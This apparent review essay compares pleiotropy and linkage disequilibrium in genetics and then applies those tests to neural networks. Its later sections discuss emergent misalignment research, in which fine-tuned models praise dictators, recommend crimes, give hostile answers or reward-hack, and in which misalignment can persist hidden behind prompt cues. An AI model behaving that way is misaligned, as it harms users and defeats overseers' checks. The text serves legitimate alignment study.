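Hill and Xu-Sheng Zhang (not Jianzhi Zhang) challenged the counts in *On the pleiotropic structure of the genotype-phenotype map* (2012). They analysed models in which every locus affects every trait by a variable amount, and found that such models can produce counts and apparent modules like those in the experimental data. They argued that conclusions about limited pleiotropy depend heavily on statistical assumptions such as the significance level.

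Suppose, for example, that a mutation affects all 279 traits in a yeast experiment. Its true effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each measured effect has a standard error of 1. The experimenter counts an effect only if its p-value is below 0.001, which requires a measured effect of at least 3.29 in either direction. The variances of the true effects and the errors add up to 2, so the measured effects have a standard deviation of 1.41. The cut-off is therefore 2.33 standard deviations from zero, and only 2% of the measured effects lie beyond it. The experimenter will report that the mutation affects about six of the 279 traits, close to the real median of seven.

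More replication shrinks the standard error and raises the count:

| Measurements per trait | Standard error | Share of traits with p < 0.001 | Traits counted, out of 279 |
|---|---|---|---|
| as in the example | 1 | 2% | 6 |
| 4 times as many | 0.5 | 14% | 39 |
| 100 times as many | 0.1 | 74% | 207 |

If the mutation affected only six traits, all of them strongly, the count would stay near six no matter how many times the experimenter repeated the measurements. So whether the count levels off is better evidence about pleiotropy than the count itself.

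The threshold can also make β look larger than it is. Suppose a second mutation has true effects with a standard deviation of 2, measured with the same standard error of 1 as the first. It will appear to affect 14% of traits, seven times as many as the first mutation, because more of its effects pass the test. Its significant effects will also be about 15% larger on average. Adding up only the two mutations' significant effects gives a β of about 0.57, although both mutations affect every trait. This is close to the 0.60 that Wang and colleagues reported, so a β slightly above 0.5 is weak evidence that more pleiotropic mutations have larger effects on each trait.

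Apparent modules can arise in the same way if mutations tend to affect related traits similarly. In the first example, suppose that the true effects on two related traits have a correlation of 0.8. If the effect on one passes the threshold, the effect on the other has about a 9% chance of passing, compared with 2% for an unrelated trait. The significant links will then cluster into groups, and a comparison with rewired networks will detect them. These clusters reflect real correlations between effects, but they don't show that a mutation has no effect outside its group.

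Given suitable effect sizes, either hypothesis would lead us to expect a median of about seven traits out of 279, so these calculations don't show that pleiotropy is universal.

### What the surveys left out

Paaby and Rockman separately objected that the yeast counts cover only cells that survive the loss of a gene. Researchers scored cell shape in 4,718 surviving mutants, but the yeast collection also includes 1,105 deletions that kill the cell, about 19% of the combined total. Paaby and Rockman count a lethal deletion as affecting every trait, since any trait will differ between a living cell and a dead one. When they added these deletions, the L-shaped distribution became U-shaped, with a second peak at the maximum.

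Zhang and Günter Wagner replied that lethal deletions can't contribute to evolution and are therefore uninformative. Paaby and Rockman answered that mutations too pleiotropic to contribute to evolution are direct evidence that pleiotropy constrains it. That is a good argument for including lethal deletions when estimating the constraint. But death changes every trait by definition, so the second peak doesn't show how many traits the missing gene normally influences. It also doesn't show how many traits a milder mutation in the same gene would change, and Paaby and Rockman admit that the data needed to find out don't exist.

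The growth experiments also omit general effects on growth, because they count an environment only if a deletion affects growth there differently than in standard conditions. A deletion that slows growth equally in every environment therefore scores zero.

Researchers have also drawn opposite conclusions from the same data. More than a third of the surviving yeast mutants had significant changes in at least two aspects of cell shape, and the original researchers called this widespread pleiotropy. Wang and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 defects per gene in the nematode data and considered pleiotropy low. Zou, Sriswasdi and colleagues had analysed the same screen in *Systematic Analysis of Pleiotropy in C. elegans Early Embryogenesis* (2008), found an average of seven, and concluded that pleiotropy was extensive. They proposed that the genes form partly overlapping modules connected by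 pleiotropic genes. All the genes in that screen are essential, so by Paaby and Rockman's reasoning each one affects every trait of the adult worm.

Using deletions could also raise the counts, since deletions usually disrupt more than natural variants do. But natural mutations can be highly pleiotropic too, for example when they give a protein a harmful new activity, as in Huntington's disease.

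### Which hypothesis needs to be disproved?

Wagner and Jianzhi Zhang objected to using universal pleiotropy as the starting assumption. Whenever an experiment finds no effect, a supporter can say the effect was too small to detect. No result could then disprove the hypothesis, so Wagner and Zhang did not consider it scientific. They argued that researchers should assume a gene has no effect on a trait until the data show otherwise. Zhang added that if every mutation affects every trait, we learn nothing from the statement that a particular gene affects a particular trait.

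Paaby and Rockman agree that nobody can test Kacser and Burns's strong claim, but they think a weaker version is testable. In this version, a mutation may affect any trait, and its effects follow a distribution that can include zero. The model predicts the sizes of all the effects, including those below the threshold. Modular pleiotropy is then a special case in which most effects outside one group of traits are zero, and researchers can test whether it fits the data better than the general model.

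In the example of 279 traits, the mutation that affects every trait and one that strongly affects only 2% of them both produce about six significant effects. But if every trait is affected, about 44 of the 279 measured effects should be more than two standard errors from zero. If only 2% are affected, about 18 should be, of which six are real and 12 are due to chance. An experimenter could see this difference without identifying any of the additional affected traits. In a real experiment, the comparison would have to allow for correlated errors, because many of the traits are measured on the same cells.

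Wang and colleagues' own data seem to fit the broader model at least as well. For most yeast deletions, the effects on the 279 traits were approximately normally distributed around zero, and deletions with a wider distribution had significant effects on more traits. If a deletion affected only a few traits, most of its measured effects should form a narrow peak caused by measurement error, with a few values far outside it. Measurement error could account for part of the normal shape, though, so this evidence isn't decisive.

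Wagner and Zhang's objection still applies to very small effects. If the true effects on most traits have a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 1, an experimenter would need 10,000 times as many measurements to make the standard error equally small relative to the effects. Below some limit, the data can't distinguish tiny effects from exact zeros. Researchers can use the general model to test whether many effects are larger than that limit, but not to confirm that every trait is affected.

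### Evidence that doesn't depend on single effects

Other methods estimate the total amount of pleiotropy without detecting each effect separately. Paaby and Rockman cite estimates of how quickly new mutations increase the variance of a trait, which imply that about a tenth of all mutations affect a typical measured trait. If that holds across traits, the average mutation affects about a tenth of them, because both figures are the share of mutation-trait pairs in which the mutation has an effect. With 1,000 traits, that is about 100 per mutation.

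The estimate of a tenth is approximate because it depends on assumptions about how large mutational effects are. It is only slightly higher than the 8.6% for mouse skeletons and the 9% for nematode embryos, although those figures are medians. Even at percentages this low, few traits can mutate independently. If each mutation affected only one group of traits and the groups didn't overlap, there could be only about ten groups.

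Artificial selection provides another estimate. If the selected alleles have harmful side effects, natural selection will work against them and the response will be smaller than expected from the trait's heritability. The shortfall reflects the combined harm of all the side effects, including those on traits nobody measured. Researchers need to rule out other causes of a poor response, such as inbreeding.

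Christodoulaki, Nolte and colleagues (2022) used a related method in *Natural variation in Drosophila shows weak pleiotropic effects*. They mixed populations of the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* that had adapted separately to the same new environment through different sets of genes. The earlier changes in allele frequency had measurable harmful effects on fitness, which the researchers attributed to pleiotropy. Many loci contributed to these effects, each of them weakly. This fits universal pleiotropy with mostly small effects, but the researchers suggested that modular control of gene activity limited the harm, so the result doesn't settle the dispute.

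Mutations that lengthen life provide indirect evidence. Genes are easily disabled by mutation, so if disabling a gene lengthened life and did no harm, the disabled version should often have spread by natural selection already. When researchers examined long-lived fly and worm mutants closely, they usually found effects on reproduction or resistance to stress as well. Screens that measured only life span would have missed these effects.

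### Few effects at home, more elsewhere

The number of effects that matter can also depend on the environment. In *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy of adaptation*, Kinsler, Geiler-Samerotte and Petrov (2020) took hundreds of yeast mutants that had adapted to a shortage of glucose and measured how their fitness changed with conditions. They then inferred how many underlying traits they needed to explain the pattern, without having to choose or measure those traits directly.

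A few inferred traits predicted the mutants' fitness in conditions close to those in which they had evolved. Some traits that hardly mattered there strongly affected fitness in very different conditions. The researchers therefore called the mutations locally modular and globally pleiotropic. In Fisher's terms, a mutation may move an organism along many axes, but only a few of them affect fitness in any one environment. This helps explain why estimates of the number of axes are low even though a mutation can change many traits.

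*Barcoded bulk QTL mapping reveals highly polygenic and epistatic architecture*, a large study of yeast growth, also found widespread overlap between environments. It identified 449 genes where leading variants in or near the gene affected more than one of 18 traits, and most of the QTLs were in or near these genes. The earlier deletion experiments had found effects in three or more environments for only 5% of mutants. The mapping study may have found more overlap partly because it could detect smaller effects, as Hill and Zhang would predict. But it also included similar environments, such as the same rich medium at several temperatures, and it grouped variants by gene, so some of the overlap could come from separate variants close together.

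### The omnigenic model

Boyle, Li and Pritchard revived the idea of nearly universal pleiotropy in 2017 with the omnigenic model, which tries to explain why GWAS associations are spread across so much of the genome. In the model, core genes affect a trait directly, often strongly, while peripheral genes affect it indirectly through the networks in which genes regulate one another. These networks are so densely connected that most genes can influence most traits at least slightly.

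Small effects can account for most of a trait's genetic variance if there are enough of them. Suppose ten core genes each carry a variant with an effect of 0.1, and 10,000 peripheral genes each carry one with an effect of 0.01. With equal allele frequencies and no LD, a variant's contribution to the variance is proportional to its squared effect. The core genes contribute 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and the peripheral genes contribute 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, ten times as much.

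The model began as an account of how many genes affect a trait, but it also implies a great deal of pleiotropy, because if most genes affect a typical trait, the average gene must affect most traits. Unlike Kacser and Burns, its supporters distinguish large direct effects from small indirect ones, so a gene can be central to one group of traits and peripheral to the rest.

In *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits* (2025), Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues treat the omnigenic model as a form of universal pleiotropy and judge that recent studies favour the modular model. They compared records of inherited human diseases and mouse mutants with GWAS from the UK Biobank and FinnGen, a large Finnish study. These databases record detected effects, so they are good evidence that the larger effects are modular, but much weaker evidence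 that small effects are absent.

*Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects* takes a middle position, accepting that a mutation may affect all traits but arguing that a gene's position in the regulatory network determines how large those effects are. The important quantity is then the gene's "effective pleiotropy", which researchers can measure and compare. The paper notes that even if every gene affects every trait, estimates of pleiotropy can differ between genes because effects on different traits are correlated.

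*Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts* reports results that also fit a division into stable core effects and changeable peripheral ones. The researchers knocked out 100 genes for transcription factors, proteins that regulate other genes, in two yeast strains. About 85% of the resulting changes in gene activity differed between the strains. The shared changes tended to involve genes related to the missing protein's function.

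Thresholds could explain part of this figure too. Suppose the earlier mutation, whose true effects and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, has identical true effects in two strains. An effect that passes the 0.001 threshold in one strain has only about a 13% chance of passing it in the other, so about 87% of the significant effects would seem specific to one strain. With four times as many measurements, the share would still be nearly half. To show that an effect differs between strains, researchers need to test the difference directly, not just compare two lists of significant effects.

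### From whether to how strongly

If even the weaker forms of universal pleiotropy are right, asking whether pleiotropy links two traits is less useful than asking how strongly it links them. A count of affected traits doesn't measure that strength. Two mutations may each affect 100 traits, but one may affect them all equally while the other has nearly all its effect on five. Zhang suggests measuring pleiotropy by the standard deviation of a mutation's effects across traits, which should depend less on the experiment's sensitivity. Paaby and Rockman also want measures that don't rely on a significance threshold. A standard deviation alone still can't distinguish many moderate effects from a few large ones, so researchers would also have to report the shape of the distribution.

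Universal pleiotropy wouldn't make all traits genetically correlated, because effects at different loci can cancel. If 1,000 loci affect two traits, but their effects on one are unrelated to their effects on the other, the genetic correlation without LD will typically be within about 0.03 of zero. A correlation as strong as the radishes' 0.85 requires either LD or loci that consistently affect both traits in the same direction.

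The tests for LD remain useful even if pleiotropy is universal. Random mating still shows how much of a correlation depends on LD that recombination can remove. In fine mapping, the hypothesis of two separate causal variants would be strictly false, because each variant would affect both traits. But suppose one variant raises trait 1 by 0.15 standard deviations per copy and trait 2 by 0.001, while its neighbour does the reverse. With an allele frequency of 0.5, the larger effect would be expected to reach the usual significance threshold in a GWAS of about 2,600 people, and the smaller one in a GWAS of about 60 million. A researcher who reports two separate variants will be right for most practical purposes, and a therapy that targets one of them will hardly change the other trait.

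Small side effects matter more when selection changes many loci at once. If a breeder replaces 1,000 alleles, and each replacement lowers an unselected trait by 0.001 standard deviations, the trait falls by one standard deviation. If the side effects have random signs, the typical change is about 0.03 standard deviations.

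## Recombination and selection as tests on neural networks

Training a neural network changes millions or billions of numbers at once, often with unintended side effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a 2025 example in which Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. As with traits in genetics, these behaviours may depend on the same internal component (a shared mechanism), or they may appear together only because the data or the training process paired them (co-occurrence).

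A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which are random at first. During training, gradient descent measures the error between the network's output and the desired output, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, which is called pre-training. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller dataset, such as 6,000 questions with example answers.

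### What could stand for gene, trait and population

A network's behaviour can serve as a trait if researchers measure it on a fixed set of inputs, for example as the share of answers in Spanish. A gene has no equally close counterpart in a network. A single weight rarely has an identifiable effect of its own, so researchers usually study larger components, whose boundaries they have to choose.

| Genetics | Neural networks |
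|---|---|
| Trait | A behaviour, measured on a fixed set of inputs |
| Locus | An internal component, such as a group of weights |
| Variant | A difference in that component between two networks |
| Pleiotropy | Shared mechanism |
| Linkage disequilibrium | Co-occurrence |
| Random mating | Retraining on data in which the behaviours occur in every combination |
| Artificial selection | Fine-tuning on one behaviour |

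LD is a property of a population, so anyone who looks for its counterpart in networks has to say what varies, which could be the training examples. Waterbirds, a standard dataset, consists of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) report in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that the two groups with matching bird and background have 3,498 and 1,057 images, and the two mismatched groups have 184 and 56. *D* between bird and background is therefore 0.16, and their correlation is 0.87.

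The population could also be a set of training runs. If a researcher trains 100 networks from different random starting weights, those that flatter users more may also make more mistakes. Or the population could be the models that companies have released, where something like population structure may cause a correlation. A company that filters both rude and dangerous answers out of its data will release models that score low on both, even if the two behaviours have nothing in common inside the network.

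The main difference from genetics is that training can turn co-occurrence in the data into a shared mechanism inside the network. Imagine a network with only three weights, all starting at zero. Weight *u* affects only behaviour 1, *v* affects only behaviour 2, and *s* affects both, so the strength of behaviour 1 is *u* + *s* and that of behaviour 2 is *v* + *s*. Gradient descent changes *u* in proportion to the error in behaviour 1, *v* in proportion to the error in behaviour 2, and *s* in proportion to the sum of the two errors. At every point in training, *s* therefore equals *u* + *v*, which determines where the weights end up:

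| Training data | *u* | *v* | *s* | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both behaviours, always together | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Behaviour 1, with no information about behaviour 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Behaviour 1, with behaviour 2 always absent | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the data only paired the two behaviours, but two-thirds of each now depends on the shared weight, so lowering that weight would weaken both. Alleles in LD, by contrast, keep their separate effects however many generations they are inherited together.

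### Retraining on all four combinations

The counterpart of random mating is to rebuild the data. Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model on 1,000 answers, of which 450 are flattering and wrong, 450 are neither, 50 are only flattering and 50 are only wrong. *D* is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. The fine-tuned model's answers to new questions show a similar pattern, with a *D* of 0.15. A researcher then writes a balanced dataset with 250 answers of each kind, which sets *D* to zero in one step, and fine-tunes the original model on that instead. These are three possible results for 1,000 answers to new questions:

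| Result | Flattering and wrong | Only flattering | Only wrong | Neither | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coupling disappears | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| The coupling weakens | 310 | 190 | 190 | 310 | 0.06 |
| The coupling stays the same | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 0.15 |

If the coupling disappears, it depended on the pairing in the fine-tuning data, but the network may still have a shared component. In the last row of the three-weight example, a third of behaviour 1 still comes from the shared weight, and behaviour 2 is absent only because *v* cancels that weight's effect on it. If the coupling weakens from 0.15 to 0.06, the pairing accounted for 60% of the original coupling.

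If the coupling stays the same, the fine-tuning data didn't cause it. Flattery and error may share a mechanism that would exist whatever the data. They may also have occurred together in the pre-training text, and 1,000 balanced examples may be too few to undo what the model learned from billions of sentences. To rule out pre-training as the cause, the researcher would have to rebalance that text as well and retrain the model from random weights, which is very expensive for a large model.

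The starting point matters even for fine-tuning. If the researcher continues from a model already trained on the paired data, the experiment shows whether more training can undo the coupling, not what caused it. Geneticists don't have to choose a starting point, because LD can't create a pleiotropic locus that would remain after random mating.

### Birds, backgrounds and the last layer

Experiments on spurious correlations come close to this design. A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that helps a network guess the right answer but isn't part of what makes that answer right, such as the water behind a water bird. In these experiments, the training data pair two features of the input rather than two behaviours, so the parallel with genetics is looser.

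Kirichenko and colleagues trained an image network on versions of Waterbirds with different amounts of co-occurrence. They reported its accuracy on whichever of the four groups it did worst on, and tested it again on birds against plain grey:

| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
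| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Balancing the data removed most of the dependence on the background. More surprisingly, the last column shows that a network that had never seen a mismatched bird in this training recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as one trained on balanced data. It had evidently learned separate features for bird and background, but gave the background too much weight in its answer. The network had already been pre-trained on a large collection of photographs, which probably helped it to recognise birds independently of their background.

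Kirichenko and colleagues reduced such errors by replacing only the network's last layer, the final set of weights that combines the network's features into an answer. In 2022 many researchers thought that avoiding these errors required careful training of the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the new last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers from all four groups. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background no longer helped on ordinary images. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, where blond men made up 1% of the images, worst-group accuracy for hair colour rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

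When this method succeeds, it is good evidence against a shared mechanism in the earlier layers, since reweighting the features could not separate bird from background if the network had only one feature for both. Failure is harder to interpret, because when two features always occur together, a network may never learn the harder one, and reweighting cannot recover it. Kirichenko and colleagues also used images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the two halves matched in every training image, the networks ignored the bottom half and got 0% of the mismatched images right. The researchers could still recover the bottom half from the networks' features when it showed a digit or a piece of clothing, but they were much less successful when it showed a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognise than a digit.

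Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data. They found that it can improve accuracy for the worst-performing group but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues' own results also suggest that the method is only a partial fix. Image networks tend to classify objects by texture rather than shape. When the two conflicted, a standard network went by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, but a network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%.

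### Why averaging two networks is not a cross

A cross between two plants works because each locus sits at the same place in both parents. Two networks trained from different random starting weights have no such correspondence, even if they behave identically, so averaging their weights does not work as a cross.

One simple network has two units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The first unit receives *x*, the second receives −*x*, and the network adds their outputs, so it returns 3 for both 3 and −3. A second network has the same units in the opposite order, so it gives the same answers. If we average the two networks' weights, both units of the offspring receive zero, and it returns zero for every input. Taking the first unit from the first network and the second unit from the second doesn't help, because the offspring then has two copies of the same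 unit and returns 6 for 3 and 0 for −3.

Networks fine-tuned from the same starting model correspond much better, but averaging them still doesn't test for a shared mechanism. A cross is informative because some offspring inherit one allele without the other, whereas an average contains half of every difference between the parents. In the three-weight example, averaging a network that has both behaviours at full strength with one that has neither leaves both behaviours at half strength, whether they came from the shared weight or from *u* and *v* separately.

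In real networks, the effects of weight changes may not even add up. Nadaf fine-tuned one model separately on bad data from four domains, then added the four sets of weight changes together. He measured how much each version raised the probability of harmful answers to unrelated questions. Three of the four sets raised it more on their own than all four did combined.

### Separating Spanish from capital letters

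Researchers can sometimes separate two behaviours without rebuilding the data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both in ordinary conversation. When the researchers repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." before every example, and tested the model without that instruction, it answered in English but still often in capitals. When they trained it with an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and hardly ever in capitals.

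Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction already makes the model speak Spanish, so training has little error left to correct for that behaviour. This corresponds to the last row of the three-weight example, where training has to produce one behaviour without adding to the other. The experiment shows that two behaviours that always occur together in the data need not be permanently tied together. It doesn't show that they are wholly independent inside the model, and the Spanish instruction also weakened the learning of capitals in GPT-4.1, though not in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

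Anthropic has used the method on its models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to company risk reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). The same paper cites evidence that the method only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores and may find ways to score highly without doing the task.

The separation can also depend on context. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites a finding that training with a fixed instruction can make both wanted and unwanted behaviours conditional on features of the prompt. If so, a behaviour may seem to have disappeared when it still occurs in a context that the test didn't include.

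### Selecting for one harmful behaviour

The neural network counterpart of artificial selection is to fine-tune on one behaviour and measure the others. Selection can only change the frequency of existing variants, whereas gradient descent calculates a new change for every weight. But the experiments have the same structure, with a direct response in the selected trait or trained behaviour and correlated responses in the others.

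In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, and it gave harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. They called this effect of training on a narrow harmful task emergent misalignment. According to Nadaf, the training set had 6,000 examples, and the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. As a control, Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of insecure code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code itself could not have been the whole cause.

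In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later used controls that resemble an unselected line even more closely. They fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful answers to medical, legal or security questions, and others on good answers from the same domain. They then asked each version eight unrelated questions, 30 times each. After harmful fine-tuning, 17% to 35% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and domain. After benign fine-tuning, no version gave more than one misaligned answer in 240.

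Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same contrast in GPT-4o with advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Misalignment appeared even when only some of the training data was harmful, with 25% of the health advice wrong or 75% of the code insecure. It also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer and no examples of bad answers.

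Harmless training data can also cause misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became misaligned. Fine-tuning on popular tastes did not have this effect.

These rates depend on how researchers count misaligned answers. Another language model usually grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above about 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the rate for identical answers shifted substantially with the grader and the thresholds. Nadaf noticed that his grader used only about ten different scores, so the rate mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score. Counts of pleiotropic effects also change with the threshold.

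The controls don't always give the expected result either. Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight model on Betley and colleagues' two code datasets. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version, the reverse of the original result. The contrast may be hard to measure at such low rates, but the evidence from code is weaker than the evidence from harmful advice.

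Selection can also run in reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that misalignment vanished after a few good examples, but traces most of this to a difference in response length. Once the lengths were similar, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. A control therefore has to match the form of the data as well as its subject.

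### Training one behaviour without the other

Conner and colleagues made two radish traits diverge by selecting against their correlation. Researchers have tried the same approach with emergent misalignment, training the narrow behaviour while suppressing the broad one.

Tan and colleagues placed the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every training example. Whether the examples taught insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes, the model learned the narrow behaviour but gave far fewer misaligned answers when they removed the sentence. A similar sentence that didn't mention the bad behaviour didn't have this effect. They argue that the security course in Betley and colleagues' control works the same way, by explaining the insecure code in advance.

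*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several other methods. Penalising the model for straying from its original answers reduced the broad misalignment but made some tasks much harder to learn. Mixing carefully chosen examples of safe behaviour into the harmful data reduced the misalignment and still let the model learn the narrow task.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) separated several behaviours in one dataset. The researchers gave risky advice a distinctive style, such as German, verse or capital letters, and marked it with a special token. The style spread to answers without the token, while the misalignment spread much less. So the method still lets the model learn some things from the marked examples.

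As with the radishes, moving two behaviours apart doesn't show that they share no mechanism. In the last row of the three-weight example, a third of behaviour 1 comes from the shared weight, and behaviour 2 is absent only because *v* cancels that weight's effect. If some context switched off *v*, behaviour 2 would return at a third of its full strength.

Something like this seems to happen in practice. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three remedies: diluting harmful data with harmless data, fine-tuning on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three could appear to work on standard questions but leave models as broadly misaligned as before when the prompt contained certain cues. Tan and colleagues had already found that a short prompt about the security of the code the model writes brought back misalignment in a model trained with their method. An experimenter who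 tests only ordinary questions can therefore conclude that a correlated response is absent when it is hidden.

### Shared mechanism or earlier association

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to characters that a model learns during pre-training. Fiction, jokes and arguments on the internet contain many people who give bad advice and are also cruel or dishonest. If the model represents such a character internally, strengthening that representation makes bad advice more likely, which reduces the fine-tuning error, but it also makes the character's other behavior more likely. The team found an internal direction representing such a character that was more active in all their misaligned models.

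If they are right, the behaviours share a mechanism in the model that researchers fine-tune, and they share it because they occurred together in text the model was trained on earlier. Shared mechanism and co-occurrence would then both be correct explanations. In genetic terms, LD in one population would have become pleiotropy in the next.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that one character explains the effect. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they measured how close 822 test questions were to the training data in the model's internal representation. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with only −0.07 in the original models. A complete change of character should have affected near and distant questions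 more evenly.

Li and colleagues also rewrote medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Changing the format cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. They see the spread of misalignment as ordinary generalization, which is strongest for questions that resemble the training data. This is a good argument against a single switch that turns every behaviour bad at once, but a weaker one against shared mechanisms in general, because a shared mechanism can also affect similar questions more than distant ones.

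The two sides agree that the link between the behaviours exists before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict which answers would be misaligned afterwards. They also varied the course of training to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well with less broad misalignment, but found no strong examples.

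Their failure doesn't show that the narrow task requires the broad change. In the second row of the three-weight example, *u* alone could have produced behaviour 1, but gradient descent also used the shared weight because it reduced the error just as effectively. Behaviour 2 therefore rose to half strength, although the data contained nothing about it. A correlated response in a network shows which components training used, but other components might have worked as well.

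Geneticists can also select for each of two traits in separate lines and compare how much the other trait changes. Nadaf ran a similar test by training separately on harmful financial advice and harmful medical advice. Financial training raised his measure of misalignment on medical questions by 51 units, while medical training raised it on financial questions by only 11. Both effects are positive, as a shared mechanism predicts. The difference in size is not evidence against a shared mechanism, because the two datasets may have changed the behaviours they directly trained by different amounts.

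None of this shows where the link came from. Vetter and colleagues looked for its origin by searching a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the internal features behind misalignment. These included many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the documents mostly made the models incoherent. But when a language model turned the same content into questions and answers, fine-tuning on these produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers in one model, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents. So both the content and its form matter. The search doesn't show that such documents created the features, and the researchers had to use a public collection of text because the models' pre-training data are secret.

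Tan and colleagues did control the earlier association in a small experiment. They first trained a model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice." and in Spanish when told "You are Bob." They then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish, each preceded by one of these sentences. "You are Bob." reduced the learning of Spanish about as much as a direct instruction to speak Spanish did, while "You are Alice." reduced the learning of capitals less. The association that the researchers had trained into the model therefore changed which behaviour spread later. To run the same experiment on emergent misalignment, researchers would remove villains who give bad advice from the pre-training text, or add villains who give good advice, and then repeat the harmful fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues describe adding or removing such documents as the direct test, but it was beyond their computing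 budget.

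## Random perturbation and localization as tests on neural networks

Removing villains from the pre-training text could show where the link between two behaviours came from, but it would mean training a new model. To find out whether a finished model has a shared mechanism, researchers can add random changes to many copies of it and see which behaviours change together, as geneticists do with new mutations. Or they can search for the component behind each behaviour, as geneticists do in fine mapping.

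### Random changes in many copies

In a mutation-accumulation experiment, a geneticist founds many lines from one inbred ancestor and breeds each line from one or two randomly chosen parents per generation. Selection then has little effect, and each line accumulates its own random mutations. If the lines that become taller also tend to become thicker, the same mutations probably affect both traits. Separate mutations for height and thickness can occur in the same line by chance, but these coincidences average out over many lines. The mutational covariance is the covariance that new mutations add each generation, and the M matrix contains its values for all pairs of traits.

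A researcher can do the same with a trained network:

1. Make *N* exact copies of it.
2. Add random noise to every weight in each copy, using the same standard deviation σ throughout.
3. Score every copy on every behaviour, and subtract the original network's score. The result, Δ(*i*,*j*), is the change in behaviour *j* in copy *i*.
4. For each pair of behaviours *j* and *k*, compute

M(*j*,*k*) = Σᵢ [Δ(*i*,*j*) − mean Δ(*j*)] × [Δ(*i*,*k*) − mean Δ(*k*)] / (*N* − 1)

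Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives a correlation. The researcher must keep all the copies, because keeping only those with the best total score would create a negative covariance, as happens when a breeder selects on a combined score. The noise must also be equally strong in every copy. Otherwise the copies with more noise will tend to do worse on everything, and unrelated behaviours will seem linked.

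Let *a* be the effect of a unit change in one weight on behaviour 1, and *b* its effect on behaviour 2. For small amounts of noise, the covariance is σ² Σ *ab*, summed over all weights. This resembles the pleiotropy term of the genetic covariance. There is no LD term, because the noise is independent across weights.

In the three-weight network from the previous section, *u* affects behaviour 1, *v* affects behaviour 2 and *s* affects both. Adding independent noise of variance σ² to each weight gives the two behaviours a covariance of σ² and a variance of 2σ² each, so their correlation is 0.5. The correlation is still 0.5 when *v* cancels the effect of *s* and behaviour 2 is therefore absent. Noise can therefore reveal a shared component that an ordinary test of the two behaviours would miss. But the correlation is also 0.5 before any training, so it doesn't show how much the trained network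 relies on that component.

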